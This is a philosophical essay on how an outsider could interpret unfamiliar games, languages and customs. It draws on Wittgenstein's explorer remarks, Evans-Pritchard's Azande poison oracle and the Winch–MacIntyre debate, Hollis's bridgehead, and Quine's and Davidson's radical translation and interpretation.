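Lorini (2012), in *Can Constitutive Rules Create a Practice?*, retells the American philosopher Hubert Schwyzer's imaginary case in which every move is legal and everybody present knows the rules, yet nobody is playing. A visitor to a country called Ruritania watches two men in elaborate clothes move chess pieces according to the rules. The crowd grows more and more excited until White checkmates Black, and then everyone, including both men at the board, is relieved. When the visitor later offers his host a game, the host is horrified, because chess in Ruritania is a sacred rite. The priest enacts it once a year to find out the will of the gods, and nobody wins or loses. If White mates Black, the crops will flourish.

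Schwyzer concluded that the rite differs from the game in the part each plays in people's lives, not in what happens on the board. He also denied that the difference lies in the minds of the people making the moves. This is less convincing, since a chess player wants to checkmate his opponent and the men in Ruritania presumably don't want to beat each other. But what those men want makes sense only given the purpose of the ceremony, which a visitor could learn by asking about the crops.

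The same sequence of moves can also be a lesson. Lorini cites the philosopher Josef Schächter, who describes an instructor and a pupil taking turns and obeying all the rules while the instructor demonstrates how the pieces move. In one sense they are playing chess, but in another they are only going through its grammar. To find out which they are doing, Schächter says, we can only ask them or infer their intentions from their behaviour.

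In a later paper, *Meta-institutional Concepts*, Lorini (2014) traces the difference to the idea of winning. The rules of chess define checkmate completely and specify that a player who checkmates his opponent wins, but they don't define winning. Someone who had never heard of winning would learn only another name for checkmate. Yet "winning" means the same in football and chess, even though players win them in quite different ways. Lorini infers that a society without the idea of a competitive game could move the pieces correctly, and even castle, but could not play chess.

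This account suits chess better than it suits games in general. Nobody wins at ring-a-ring-a-roses, for example, which Wittgenstein mentions in remark 7. In *Meta-meta-institutional concepts*, Feis criticises Schwyzer's approach, classifies games by several kinds of ends, and so recommends a pluralistic view of games and practices. Still, two people who didn't care about winning, and had no idea that anyone might, would not be playing chess as we know it.

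### Could a stranger without games tell the difference?

Lorini also claims that if you do not understand what games are, you cannot understand what a chess match is, however well you know the rules. He compares this with a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which the medieval philosopher Averroës tries to explain the words "tragedy" and "comedy" in Aristotle, but has never known a theatre. Averroës sees children in the street pretending to be a muezzin and his congregation, and hears a traveller describe a performance in China, but he doesn't connect either of them with Aristotle's words because he lacks the idea of theatre.

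But people can acquire ideas. Wittgenstein allows in remark 31 that a learner may know what a piece in a game is because he has watched other people play and understood. The stranger would have to form the idea of a game, but she would not need games of her own. Whether she could form that idea depends on what she could detect in the players' behaviour.

She could find out that they were trying to win. She would learn little from one performance of Scholar's Mate, because Black plays as badly as someone who doesn't care about the result. Over a hundred games, though, she might notice that a player who had lost this way stopped moving the knight to f6 and began pushing a pawn to g6, which blocks the queen. She would see both players give up pieces when this led to checkmate but avoid giving them up for nothing. Schwyzer's visitor to Ruritania, by contrast, could find no consistent strategy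 in the moves. To interpret such evidence, the stranger needs the idea of two agents working towards incompatible ends, which she could get from watching animals fight over food. She still wouldn't know whether the contest mattered for its own sake, because a program such as AlphaZero, which learnt by playing against itself, also chooses moves that lead to mate.

Mistakes are harder to identify. In remark 54 Wittgenstein says that an observer can infer the rules of a game from how people play it, "like a natural law governing the play". He then asks how the observer distinguishes mistakes from correct play, since a planet that departed from its predicted path would not have broken a rule. He answers that players show characteristic signs of having made a mistake, like those of someone correcting a slip of the tongue. He thinks we could recognise such a correction without knowing the speaker's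 language.

A human observer would probably notice a wince or an embarrassed laugh. The stranger might not recognise either, but she could look for corrections. If a player stamps six times, breaks off, and starts again with five, and the second attempt nearly always fits the code when the first did not, she has good evidence that the first was a slip. She should not call every illegal move a mistake just because it is illegal, since she could then protect any theory of the rules from any evidence, much as the listener in the kitchen could find chess in any noise. Pinto takes remark 54 as showing that an interpreter can observe some purposeful behaviour before she knows the language. The stranger can use that behaviour to form hypotheses, then test them by predicting what the speakers will do.

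Even in chess, an observer can't identify a mistake from the movement alone. Gustafsson considers a piece that moves from c1 to b3. The move is legal for a knight but illegal for a bishop. We can tell that the piece is a bishop because it started the game on c1, where a bishop stands. If we identified pieces only by how they moved, nobody could move one wrongly.

Unlike chess pieces, words have no starting squares, and Gustafsson thinks Wittgenstein's comparison between the two breaks down at this point. His example is "The Nile River is a fortnight long", which gives a time where the usual pattern has a distance. People planning a speedboat trip would still understand it at once. An observer who treated every departure from a pattern as an error would be wrong much more often about conversation than about chess.

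The stranger could also learn from watching someone teach the game. She could see an experienced player stop a beginner's hand, put the piece back and show another move, and then see the beginner make fewer illegal moves over the following weeks. She might also notice that the teacher allowed some bad moves but never allowed others. That would help her separate the rules of chess from advice about playing well, which a list of finished games does not do directly.

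None of this requires the stranger to have played any game herself, but she does have to stay for more than one game and watch the players away from the board. Raatzsch recalls Wittgenstein's fantasy that God creates a copy of part of England in a desert and lets it exist for two minutes. Two people in it behave exactly like mathematicians doing a calculation, but we could not say that they were calculating, because nothing happens before or after those two minutes. Likewise, we could not say that the stamping pair were playing chess if their seven moves were all that had ever happened.

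A longer stay could also correct a visitor who recognised the game too quickly. Lorini cites the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's account of the Gahuku-Gama of New Guinea, who learnt football but played for days until each side had won and lost the same number of matches. A visitor who saw only one afternoon's play would assume that both teams wanted to come out ahead. If she kept a record of the results, she could discover that they stopped when they were level, even if she had never wanted to win or draw a match herself.

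## What must an explorer share with people whose language and customs are unknown?

The visitor who recorded football results could have asked the players why they stopped when they were level, provided she spoke their language. In remark 206 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks the reader to imagine being an explorer who can't ask such questions, in an unknown country with a quite unknown language. What would have to happen before you said that one person there had given an order, and that another had understood it, obeyed it or rebelled?

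Wittgenstein says that we interpret an unknown language by means of a system of reference, which is the shared human way of acting (*die gemeinsame menschliche Handlungsweise*). German physicists also use his word for a system of reference, *Bezugssystem*, for the frame against which they measure motion. The speed of a passenger on a train depends on whether we measure it from the carriage or the track. Likewise, we can't tell whether a shout is an order, a warning or a greeting without looking at what people do before and after it.

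In *Wittgenstein, Davidson, and Radical Interpretation*, Jim Hopkins describes the explorer's task as pairing sounds with actions. To take a sound as an order, she has to connect it with an action that could count as obeying or defying it. Pinto applies this to Wittgenstein's builders. The explorer notices that B fetches a slab whenever A makes a certain sound, then that other pairs of builders do the same. She also sees a builder show disapproval when his assistant brings the wrong stone. She concludes that the assistants bring slabs because they take the sound as an order to do so. This requires little of her, but she must be able to recognise disapproval.

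### Shared by whom?

Scholars disagree about who has to share this way of acting. Elizabeth Anscombe translated Wittgenstein's phrase as "the common behaviour of mankind", which suggests something found in every human being. Raatzsch follows von Savigny in calling this misleading, and prefers "human way of acting". The German *gemeinsam* means "shared", without specifying by whom. Hacker and the German philosopher Joachim Schulte, who had disagreed about this, revised Anscombe's translation in 2009 and chose "Shared human behaviour", which leaves the question open.

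Von Savigny thinks the people being observed must share the behaviour with one another. The explorer needs to find regular ways of acting within the group, but she and her own people need not act in those ways. Schulte thinks the group must also share these ways of acting with the explorer's own people. Hacker and his co-author Gordon Baker, like the Austrian philosopher Rudolf Haller, think all human beings share them. Baker and Hacker include our needs for food, drink and warmth, our sexual drives and our physical vulnerability. They add that birth and death, the sun and moon, and the cycle of the seasons make an impression on people everywhere.

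The explorer shares with the people she is watching whatever all human beings share, and they share it with one another. The dispute is therefore over how much is enough, and it matters most when the speakers are not human. An explorer might find creatures in a lake that never eat, sleep or quarrel, but arrange stones on the bottom in response to one another's clicks. If von Savigny is right, she could start at once by recording which clicks go with which arrangements. On Schulte's reading, she could start if her own people did something similar, such as laying stones when somebody calls for them, though she might be able to interpret only what was similar. On Baker and Hacker's reading, she would lack nearly everything she relies on to interpret human strangers. The creatures might still have a language, since Wittgenstein's sentence is about how we interpret one, but the sentence would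 not help her interpret theirs.

Raatzsch thinks Baker and Hacker's reading is too strong for remark 206 and its surroundings. They supported it with Wittgenstein's manuscripts, not the neighbouring remarks. Raatzsch also thinks von Savigny has failed to rule out Schulte's reading, and he leaves open the choice between von Savigny's reading and Schulte's.

Wittgenstein's phrasing of his question gives some reason to prefer Schulte's reading. He asks when *you* would say that the people gave orders, and "order" is our word. An explorer cannot apply it to behaviour that resembles no order she has ever come across, but the resemblance may be slight. It could be enough that one creature regularly does what another signals and sometimes refuses. She also doesn't need to have given or obeyed orders herself. A hermit who had only watched a sergeant drilling recruits could recognise an order in another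 country.

### Sounds without meaning, and speech without listeners

In remark 207, the people in the strange country carry on the usual human activities, and the explorer finds their actions intelligible. They also make sounds that seem to belong to an articulate language, but she can't learn it because the sounds have no regular connection with their actions. Yet the sounds are not superfluous, because if she gags one of these people, his actions fall into confusion, as ours would. Wittgenstein asks whether they have a language, with orders and reports, and replies that there is not enough regularity for us to call it "language".

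A pianist who hums as she plays is a loose analogy for this. A listener may be unable to tell from the humming which notes are coming, but the pianist might play badly if someone made her stop humming.

Baker and Hacker find Wittgenstein's example puzzling. They ask whether these people can be carrying on the usual human activities if their sounds are not speech. Without a language they would be "hairless apes", and it is hard to see how they could hold a trial or an auction. Raatzsch replies that Wittgenstein is contrasting what an explorer finds by watching with what she finds by trying to learn. While she only watches, the people seem to be giving orders and making reports. When she tries to join in, she discovers that they are not.

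On either view, people can act very much as we do and still give an explorer nothing to translate. The shared human way of acting is therefore not sufficient for interpretation, which also requires a regular link between sounds and deeds. Von Savigny stresses the constitutive claim that these people have no language because they lack this link, not because the explorer has failed to learn their language. Wittgenstein can stipulate that no link exists, but a real explorer could report only that she hadn't found one. People who changed their code every morning would also seem to her, for a long time, to lack the link.

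In remark 243 Wittgenstein imagines human beings who speak only in monologue, talking to themselves as they go about their activities. He says an explorer who watched them and listened might be able to translate their language into ours. She could then predict what they would do, because she would hear them making resolutions and decisions.

Suppose one of these people mutters a few sounds each morning and then mends his fishing net. The explorer guesses that he is resolving aloud to mend it. One wet morning he makes the same sounds, looks at the sky, adds another sound and stays indoors. She can now guess what the extra sound means and test that guess the next time it rains. People in this country never talk to anyone else, so none of them can tell her whether she is right.

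One remark earlier, Wittgenstein had said that people must agree in their judgements to communicate by language. Hopkins reconciles the two remarks by pointing out that the solitary speakers do not communicate. They use a language, and an explorer can interpret it because their words and deeds are regularly connected. If so, she can translate a language without conversing in it. But the example still assumes much that is familiar from human life. Wittgenstein's speakers encourage and blame themselves, and the explorer has presumably heard people do that at home.

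An explorer who can translate a people's language might still not understand them. Shortly before his remark about a lion that could talk, Wittgenstein says that one human being can be a complete enigma to another, and gives the example of a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions. The German behind "We cannot find our feet with them" is *Wir können uns nicht in sie finden*, literally "we cannot find ourselves in them". The English phrase suggests someone who doesn't know how to behave among the people, and the German someone who cannot imagine being one of them. A person can have either difficulty without the other. A guest at a funeral may learn where to stand and when to bow without seeing why it matters, while another guest feels the family's grief at once but stands in the wrong place.

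### Witchcraft and the poison oracle

The British anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard had to learn the language and customs of the Azande, a people of central Africa. According to Wheater, he lived among them on and off between 1926 and 1930, in a settlement with a Zande servant named Kamanga. The Azande explained many of their misfortunes by witchcraft, though he was sure witchcraft did not exist.

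In *Witchcraft*, Evans-Pritchard (1935) showed that the Azande explained misfortunes by witchcraft as well as by ordinary causes. If termites ate through the supports of a granary and it fell on a man, the Azande knew about the termites and knew that the granary would have fallen anyway. They used witchcraft to explain why it fell while that man was resting underneath. They also recognised misfortunes that had nothing to do with witches. To them, a farmer who made an avoidable mistake was incompetent, and an adulterer could not plead that he had been bewitched.

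A man who fell ill suspected neighbours he was on bad terms with, because Azande thought witches acted out of hatred, envy or greed. He put the neighbours' names to an oracle. The most authoritative oracle was *benge*, a poison like strychnine. It came from the root of a creeper, according to the Pitt Rivers Museum's record of one of Evans-Pritchard's photographs. The museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes a session. The men met away from the houses, often at the edge of the cultivated land, to keep the matter secret and to avoid pollution and witchcraft. An operator held a fowl by the beak and poured in the poison, while a questioner sat nearby and addressed the poison.

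The questioner might tell the poison to kill the fowl if a certain neighbour was making his wife ill, and to spare it if not. If the fowl died, he gave poison to another and reversed the terms, so that this fowl had to live to confirm the accusation. Sometimes both fowls died. The Azande then said that somebody had gathered the wrong creeper or broken a taboo, or that witchcraft had interfered with the poison, rather than concluding that the oracle was worthless.

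In his 1937 book, *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande*, Evans-Pritchard described a different difficulty, a contradiction in what the Azande believed about witchcraft. They believed it was a substance in the belly that sons inherited from their fathers and daughters from their mothers, and they had sometimes opened a corpse to look for it. A Zande clan consisted of people related through the male line. If one man was a witch, his father and all his father's sons must have been witches too, and so on up to the clan's founder and back down to every man in it. By the same reasoning, a corpse without the substance would clear every man in the clan. One positive and one negative examination in the same clan would make all its men both witches and not witches.

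Evans-Pritchard reported that Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept its conclusion. In practice they counted only a known witch's close paternal kin as witches, and a man's relatives might clear themselves by saying he was a bastard. He thought they did not notice the contradiction because they had no theoretical interest in the subject. His earlier paper helps explain this. Azande asked an oracle whether a man's witchcraft was making a particular person ill at the time, not whether he was a witch, and they could act on the answer without deciding anything about his clan.

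### Winch, MacIntyre and the standards of the Azande

Evans-Pritchard called the belief in witchcraft intellectually "perfectly coherent", but he also called witchcraft an imaginary offence. In *Understanding a Primitive Society*, the British philosopher Peter Winch (1964) accepted much of his description but objected to his verdict. In her *Introduction* to a later collection, Overing traces the British debates on rationality to a 1970 volume focused on Winch's article.

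*Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) observes that Winch objected to more than Evans-Pritchard's disagreement with the Azande. Evans-Pritchard wanted to say that the scientific conception of the world agrees with reality and the magical one does not. Winch thought that people distinguish the real from the unreal within a language, and that scientists do so in a way that belongs to science. Nobody could therefore use the scientific distinction as a neutral test of what the Azande were doing.

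Winch also denied that the Azande were contradicting themselves. *Synopsis of Winch* quotes his view that the one who misunderstands is the European intent on "pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go". Winch recalled a game Wittgenstein had imagined, in which whoever starts can always win by a simple trick that nobody has noticed. Once somebody points out the trick, the players no longer have a game. But the Azande went on consulting the oracle as before when somebody pointed out what their beliefs implied about clans. Winch took this as a sign that they had never been trying to build a theory of the world.

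Lerner, in *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006), quotes Winch's alternative, that Zande rites express an attitude to the contingencies of life. A farmer can protect his crops from pests, but he may also want a way to come to terms with the fact that they might fail whatever he does. Lerner thinks that writers on religion have overlooked how secular such peoples can be. Evans-Pritchard's own portrait supports him. A Zande who found that witchcraft had ruined his groundnuts was annoyed, as anyone might be at a dirty trick, rather than awestruck. The Azande also repeated tests with the terms reversed, so they evidently cared whether the answers were true. Winch may be right that they were not doing science, but a man who asked which neighbour was making his wife ill was usually trying to help her recover.

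Winch wrote the second half of his essay in reply to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who had criticised both him and Evans-Pritchard. In *Is understanding religion compatible with believing?*, MacIntyre (1964) argued that two people can share a concept while disagreeing about some of the things it applies to, but not if they disagree in every judgement that uses it. So I can't have your concepts unless I share your judgements to some degree.

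MacIntyre also noted that when a Zande rite failed, the Azande could always say that somebody present had evil thoughts, so no failure counted against the rite. He thought this belief could be called rational only among people who had no science or technology to give them standards for whether a method works, and that people who have such standards must judge the belief by them. Winch answered that the Azande had many practical skills and knew when these failed, but did not treat a rite as another technique for growing crops.

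MacIntyre's point about concepts is harder to answer, but Evans-Pritchard's experience suggests a limit to it. *Evans-Pritchard and the Witch* (Beach Combing, 2017) reprints his account of a stroll behind his hut at about midnight. He saw a bright light pass behind his servants' huts towards the homestead of a man called Tupoi, followed it and lost sight of it. The next morning an old relative of Tupoi died. People told Evans-Pritchard that he had seen witchcraft on its way to its victim, but he thought somebody had probably lit a handful of grass to see by.

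Evans-Pritchard disagreed with the Azande every time they called something witchcraft, yet he knew when they would do so because he agreed with them about so much else. They all accepted that the light had moved towards Tupoi's homestead and that the old man was dead. He even agreed that a careless farmer's failure was *not* witchcraft. MacIntyre's condition seems right for a whole language but too strict for a single word.

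Some readers have taken Winch to mean that no outsider may criticise another people's practices. Sharrock, in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, thinks both Winch's admirers and his critics have made too much of the Azande and lost sight of his quarrel with MacIntyre. Mounce (1973), in an article also called *Understanding a Primitive Society*, worried about a similar use of Wittgenstein by philosophers who argued that religion is a language-game with its own standards of reason, and so is safe from outside criticism. Mounce doubted that Wittgenstein would have agreed, and thought he would have been wrong if he had.

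### Hollis's bridgehead

In his introduction to Wittgenstein's notes on Frazer, Palmié asks whether anyone can translate the language-games of one form of life into those of another. The English philosopher Martin Hollis argued in two 1967 articles that an anthropologist who can report a strange belief must already have found a great deal of agreement.

One of his examples came from the Yoruba of West Africa. Ethnographers had reported that some Yoruba carried boxes covered with cowrie shells, and said that the boxes were their heads or souls and that they were protecting them from witchcraft. This might be a remarkable belief, but it might equally be a mistake in translation, and the anthropologist can't find out which by examining the boxes more closely. She has to be confident that she has the right word for "head", and she must have got that confidence from simpler conversations.

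The explorer starts with remarks about things that she and the speakers can both see, such as a cow standing in the corn. To match a sentence with the cow, she has to suppose that the speakers see roughly what she sees and usually say what is true of it. She must also suppose that they reason in some of the same ways. If a man who said that the cow was in the corn were just as willing to say that it wasn't, she couldn't tell what either sentence meant. Hollis called the sentences matched this way a bridgehead, after the ground an army must hold on the far bank of a river before it can advance. Once the explorer has enough of these sentences, she can go on to what people say about souls and witches, where she may find beliefs she thinks absurd.

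Hollis held that fieldwork could not establish these suppositions, because the anthropologist needs them before she can translate anything. He was right that she cannot suspend them all at once, but she can give up any one of them when it conflicts with what she observes. If people use the word she translated as "cow" whenever a goat appears, she will change her translation, or perhaps her assumption that they see what she sees. Davidson's principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to take speakers to be largely right, applies a similar idea to interpreting anyone.

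Lukes (1967) also distinguished context-dependent criteria of rationality from universal ones. An Englishman and a Zande can disagree about what counts as a satisfactory explanation of a death. But if the Azande did not distinguish truth from falsehood, or had no rule against contradiction, we would have no grounds for saying that they believed anything.

*Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) describes how relativists have used Azande beliefs about inherited witchcraft to argue that even logic differs from one culture to another. But the Azande can decline to draw one conclusion about clans without having a different logic. Their poison oracle works as a test only if a fowl cannot both live and die, and the second fowl can check the first only if conflicting answers can't both be right. When the answers did conflict, the Azande looked for something that had gone wrong, following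 the rule against contradiction as carefully as any of their critics.

The bridgehead consists of ordinary perceptions and very simple reasoning, without festivals, oracles or rules of inheritance, so it requires an explorer to share less than Baker and Hacker's human way of acting does. An explorer who needed no food or warmth might still see a cow and notice what people said about it. An explorer who found her way by smell and could not see the cow would have fewer sentences to start from.

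### Living among the Azande and reading about them

Evans-Pritchard had much more than a bridgehead to work from. He kept a supply of poison for his household and neighbours, who used it to decide their affairs, and he remarked that this was as satisfactory a way of running a home as any other he knew. He took part in the practice without believing in it. He learnt about witch-doctors largely from Kamanga, who trained as one and reported back to him.

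Winch and MacIntyre relied on books. A careful reader of Evans-Pritchard who has never shared Zande culture can still say what a Zande would think if both fowls died, and why he would want his house far from his neighbours' (witchcraft was supposed to be weaker at a distance). This is good evidence that an interpreter can say what people mean without sharing their culture, even if somebody had to live among them to write the book.

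As with the historian of duelling, it is harder to tell how much Evans-Pritchard and his readers relied on the human form of life, which they already shared with the Azande. Nobody had to teach them that sick people are frightened or that envy can turn into malice. An observer with no such experience could have recorded when the Azande consulted the oracle and whose names they put to it, and might have learnt to predict both. But she would probably have taken longer to guess that keeping a list of quarrels would help.

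Explorers can also go wrong by assuming that other people feel as they would. Wittgenstein complained that Frazer could not imagine a priest who was not basically an English parson of his own time. Similarly, a European who knows how it feels to be accused of something serious might expect a Zande to be terrified when the oracle named him as a witch. Evans-Pritchard found that, unless somebody had died, the accused man said he was sorry and had known nothing about it. He then blew water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill, and everyone considered the matter closed.

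Winch argued at the end of his essay that birth, death and sexual relations set limits to any human life, and that a people's ideas of good and evil will always be connected with them. Baker and Hacker give a similar list of what human beings share. If Winch was right, an observer who had never been born and could not die might translate every question the Azande put to the poison oracle, but still not see why a family needed to ask one after a funeral.

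## Can an interpreter do without shared customs, as Davidson argued?

Evans-Pritchard learnt to interpret the Azande partly by taking part in their customs. Two American philosophers asked how far an interpreter could get without doing so. In *Word and Object*, Willard Van Orman Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who must translate a wholly unknown language by observing its speakers and their surroundings. He called this radical translation. His student Donald Davidson imagined radical interpretation, in which the interpreter must work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, knowing neither beforehand. Davidson came to think that two people could understand each other's words without sharing any customs of speech.

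### Quine's rabbit

In Quine's thought experiment, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a provisional translation, because that is what she would have said in his place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how she tests it. Once she thinks she knows the speaker's words for "yes" and "no", she asks "Gavagai?" while pointing to another rabbit, and he says yes. She asks again while pointing to an owl, and he says no. If whatever prompts him to accept "Gavagai" also prompts her to accept "Lo, a rabbit", the two sentences have the same "stimulus meaning", in Quine's term.

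Suppose a second linguist suspects that these people think of the world as a collection of parts. He translates the sentence as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". A whole rabbit always has parts attached to it, so every trial that supports her translation supports his too. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit points at part of one. She also couldn't settle the matter by pointing first at the ear and then at the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. She would need the speaker's word for "same", which her rival can translate as "belongs to the same rabbit as", so they would both expect the same answer.

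Quine concluded that neither translation is the right one. He thought that all the facts about meaning lie in what speakers are disposed to say in observable circumstances, and that these facts leave the choice open, so the linguist has not missed a fact that would settle it.

Davidson agreed that several theories could fit a speaker equally well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he thought the rival theories describe one structure in different ways, as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe one temperature with different numbers. He therefore didn't conclude that the speaker meant nothing in particular. The comparison seems right for the rabbit, at least for practical purposes, since both linguists would set their traps in the same place.

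Quine also defined stimulus meaning by what reaches the senses, such as a pattern of light on the eye, whereas Davidson connected sentences with rabbits and other things in the world. Davidson's approach makes it easier to imagine an interpreter with an unfamiliar body, such as a creature that finds rabbits by sonar. It would never receive the speaker's pattern of light, but it could respond to the same rabbits.

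### What a speaker holds true

Davidson's interpreter begins by finding out which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. Davidson thought she could recognise that a speaker holds a sentence true before she knew what it meant, as we might see that a witness is swearing to something in a language we don't know. Ludwig's *Davidson and Wittgenstein* quotes the example that opens Davidson's 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation", in which a man called Kurt says "Es regnet".

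The interpreter records that Kurt held "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday and that it was raining near him at the time. After many such observations of Kurt and his neighbours, she generalises that speakers of his language hold the sentence true when, and only when, it is raining near them. She takes this as evidence that "Es regnet" is true when spoken by X at time t if and only if it is raining near X at t. Because her generalisation is about when speakers hold the sentence true, she can infer when it is true only by assuming that they usually know whether it is raining.

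She needs some such assumption because Kurt holds the sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather. Davidson compared holding a sentence true to a single force that results from two others. The interpreter could work out either the meaning or the belief if she knew the other, but she knows neither. Suppose somebody suggests that "Es regnet" means that it is *not* raining, and that Kurt believes it is dry whenever he stands in the rain. Kurt can't refute this by saying the sentence in more downpours, because its defender can always attribute another false belief to him.

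Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, traces Davidson's solution to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey's work on choice. Whether somebody accepts a bet depends on how much she wants the prize and on how likely she thinks she is to win it. Ramsey found a way to hold one of these fixed while solving for the other. Davidson's interpreter holds belief fixed by applying the principle of charity: she assumes, until she finds reason not to, that Kurt believes what she would believe in his position. If he is getting wet, for example, she assumes he believes it is raining.

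### Twenty observations of one utterance

Suppose the interpreter hears Kurt say "Es regnet" on 20 occasions, and it is raining on 18 of them. If it rains nine-tenths of the time where he lives, she would expect that many even if his words had nothing to do with the weather. If it rains only a fifth of the time, she would expect about four, and the chance of 18 or more would be about one in thirty billion. In that case she can be sure that the sentence has something to do with rain, but not yet that it means "It is raining."

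On the other two occasions, Kurt was indoors with the curtains drawn while a neighbour's lawn sprinkler splashed the window. The ground outside was wet all 20 times. So Kurt was right every time if the sentence means that the ground is wet, but wrong twice if it means that it is raining.

The interpreter therefore tries some questions of her own. She asks "Es regnet?" just after a shower, when the ground is still wet, and Kurt says no. She asks again while the sprinkler is running and the curtains are open, and he says no. On another dry afternoon she closes the curtains before the sprinkler starts and asks again, and he says yes.

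| "Es regnet" means that… | Times Kurt was right, out of 20 | How he answers the interpreter's questions |
|---|---|---|
| it is raining nearby | 18 | As expected, if the sound of the sprinkler deceives him |
| the ground outside is wet | 20 | He says no when he can see wet ground |
| drops of water are falling outside | 20 | He says no when he can see the sprinkler |
| it is raining, or it is one of those two afternoons | 20 | He says yes on a third dry afternoon |
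| it is not raining | 2 | As expected only if he is nearly always wrong about weather he can see |

The best hypothesis makes Kurt wrong more often than three of its rivals do. The interpreter should still prefer it, because she can explain his mistakes. He heard water on the glass and couldn't see where it came from, and she would probably have made the same mistake. The hypothesis about the two afternoons is as contrived as the table of kitchen noises, and it fails as soon as Kurt says something new.

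### From single sentences to a whole language

Kurt can say indefinitely many things, so the interpreter can't learn his language one sentence at a time. Davidson adapted a method from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for a formal language through rules about the parts of its sentences. One rule might be that "Schnee" refers to snow, and another that "ist weiss" is true of a thing if and only if the thing is white. Together with a rule for joining a name to a description, these rules imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. If the interpreter adds that a sentence joined by "und" is true if and only if both halves are true, a few rules give truth conditions for endlessly many sentences.

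The interpreter tests the rules together by checking whether speakers hold the resulting sentences true in the circumstances the rules lead her to expect. If they don't, she can change a rule or decide that the speakers are mistaken.

Tarski took translation for granted in order to define truth. Davidson couldn't do the same because he wanted to explain meaning, and this led to an objection. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is correct to say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. A theory containing that statement would give the German sentence the wrong meaning without containing anything false.

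Davidson replied that the mistake would show up elsewhere. An interpreter who connected "Schnee" with grass couldn't make sense of somebody pointing to a snowdrift and saying "Das ist Schnee". Davidson also required the theory's statements to hold as laws, so they must remain true even if circumstances were different. If snow were grey, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, whatever the colour of grass. This answers the objection about grass, but not the one about Quine's rabbit, because a rabbit would have undetached parts even if other things were different.

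Davidson asked what information would be enough to understand a speaker and how somebody could get it. He did not claim that people who understand German know a theory of this kind, and few of them do.

### Coherence, correspondence and humanity

Davidson took the phrase "principle of charity" from the philosopher Neil Wilson, but he later called "charity" a misnomer. He thought an interpreter must see speakers as sharing a world with her and as logical in roughly the way she is because she could not understand them otherwise, not as a kindness to them.

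He eventually gave these two requirements separate names. The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to find speakers largely consistent and reasonable. She relies on it when she identifies "und" as "and" by noticing that people accept a sentence joined by it if and only if they accept both halves. The principle of correspondence requires her to find speakers largely right about their surroundings, and she relies on it when she connects "Es regnet" with rain. A person could meet one requirement and not the other, as when a man who wrongly believes his armchair is a lifeboat reasons sensibly from that belief and rations his food.

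Davidson thought that an interpreter who found no consistency in what somebody said would have found nothing to interpret, rather than a very irrational speaker. He also thought that false beliefs need many true ones around them. Stoutland, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*, quotes his remark that there must be "endless true beliefs" about a thing before anyone can have a belief about it. Davidson even wondered whether ancient people who thought the earth was flat were thinking about this earth, since they didn't know that it circles a star. That seems to go too far. They ploughed it, walked on it and could point to it, which is surely enough for their false belief to be about this earth.

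In 1973 Richard Grandy, another American philosopher, proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should attribute to speakers a pattern of beliefs, desires and connections with the world as much like her own as possible. Grandy imagined a man called Paul, who arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who is not a philosopher. The only person actually drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of Paul's sight. If we only try to make Paul right, we will say that he believes something true about a man he has never seen. It is much more sensible to say that he has a false belief about the man in front of him, since anyone could mistake water in that glass for a martini.

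Kurt's sprinkler is a similar case. An interpreter who only counted his true beliefs would conclude that he was talking about wet ground. Davidson sometimes wrote about maximising agreement, which suggests this kind of counting. But he also allowed an interpreter to attribute a false belief when what she knows about the speaker makes that reasonable, so he would treat Kurt and Paul much as Grandy does.

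Grandy's principle of humanity works well for a human reader of Evans-Pritchard. She can see that if she had grown up among people who consulted the poison oracle, she would probably have trusted it too. An interpreter who was not human would have to use her own pattern of beliefs and desires as the model. If she never felt envy, the principle would lead her to attribute as little of it as possible to the Azande, and she would misunderstand their accusations.

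Davidson pointed out that an interpreter applying the principle of charity can't check her standards of good reasoning against other people's without using those same standards to interpret them. Cavell thought that speakers are in a similar position with their own language. When they ask what *we* would say in some situation, they usually consult themselves and speak for the rest of us. In *Must We Mean What We Say?* (1969), he held that we can do this because we share "routes of interest and feeling", a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous or what counts as forgiveness.

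This helps explain why the interpreter has to start with charity. But Cavell's list is much longer than Davidson's two requirements. A listener can work out that Kurt has said it is raining without sharing his sense of humour. If Kurt looks out at a flooded picnic and says "Perfect weather", though, a listener without a similar sense of humour may be able to translate the words and still wonder whether he can see properly.

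### The child, the teacher and the table

Kurt's belief that it is raining has many causes. Water evaporated from the sea, a cloud formed, drops fell, light reached his eyes and something happened in his brain. Why is his belief about the drops rather than the cloud or the state of his eyes?

Davidson's answer was triangulation, and his usual example was a child learning the word "table". The child finds tables similar to one another and comes to make the same sound whenever she sees one. Her teacher also finds tables similar, and he finds the child's sounds similar. Davidson imagined lines connecting the child, the teacher and the table in a triangle. The child is responding to the table, because that is where her line of causes meets the teacher's. The lines don't meet in her eyes, since the teacher isn't responding to her eyes.

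Such lines can meet in more than one place, however. The lamp that lights the table also helps to cause both responses. Davidson could reply that the child and the teacher still say "table" in another room under another lamp. But that doesn't rule out the table's surface, because they see part of it whenever they see a table. Ludwig raises a deeper difficulty. Two things are similar only in some respect, and to find them similar, somebody must already think of them in a certain way, such as tables rather than brown things. If so, triangulation can't fully explain how thoughts come to be about anything, because it requires people who already have such thoughts.

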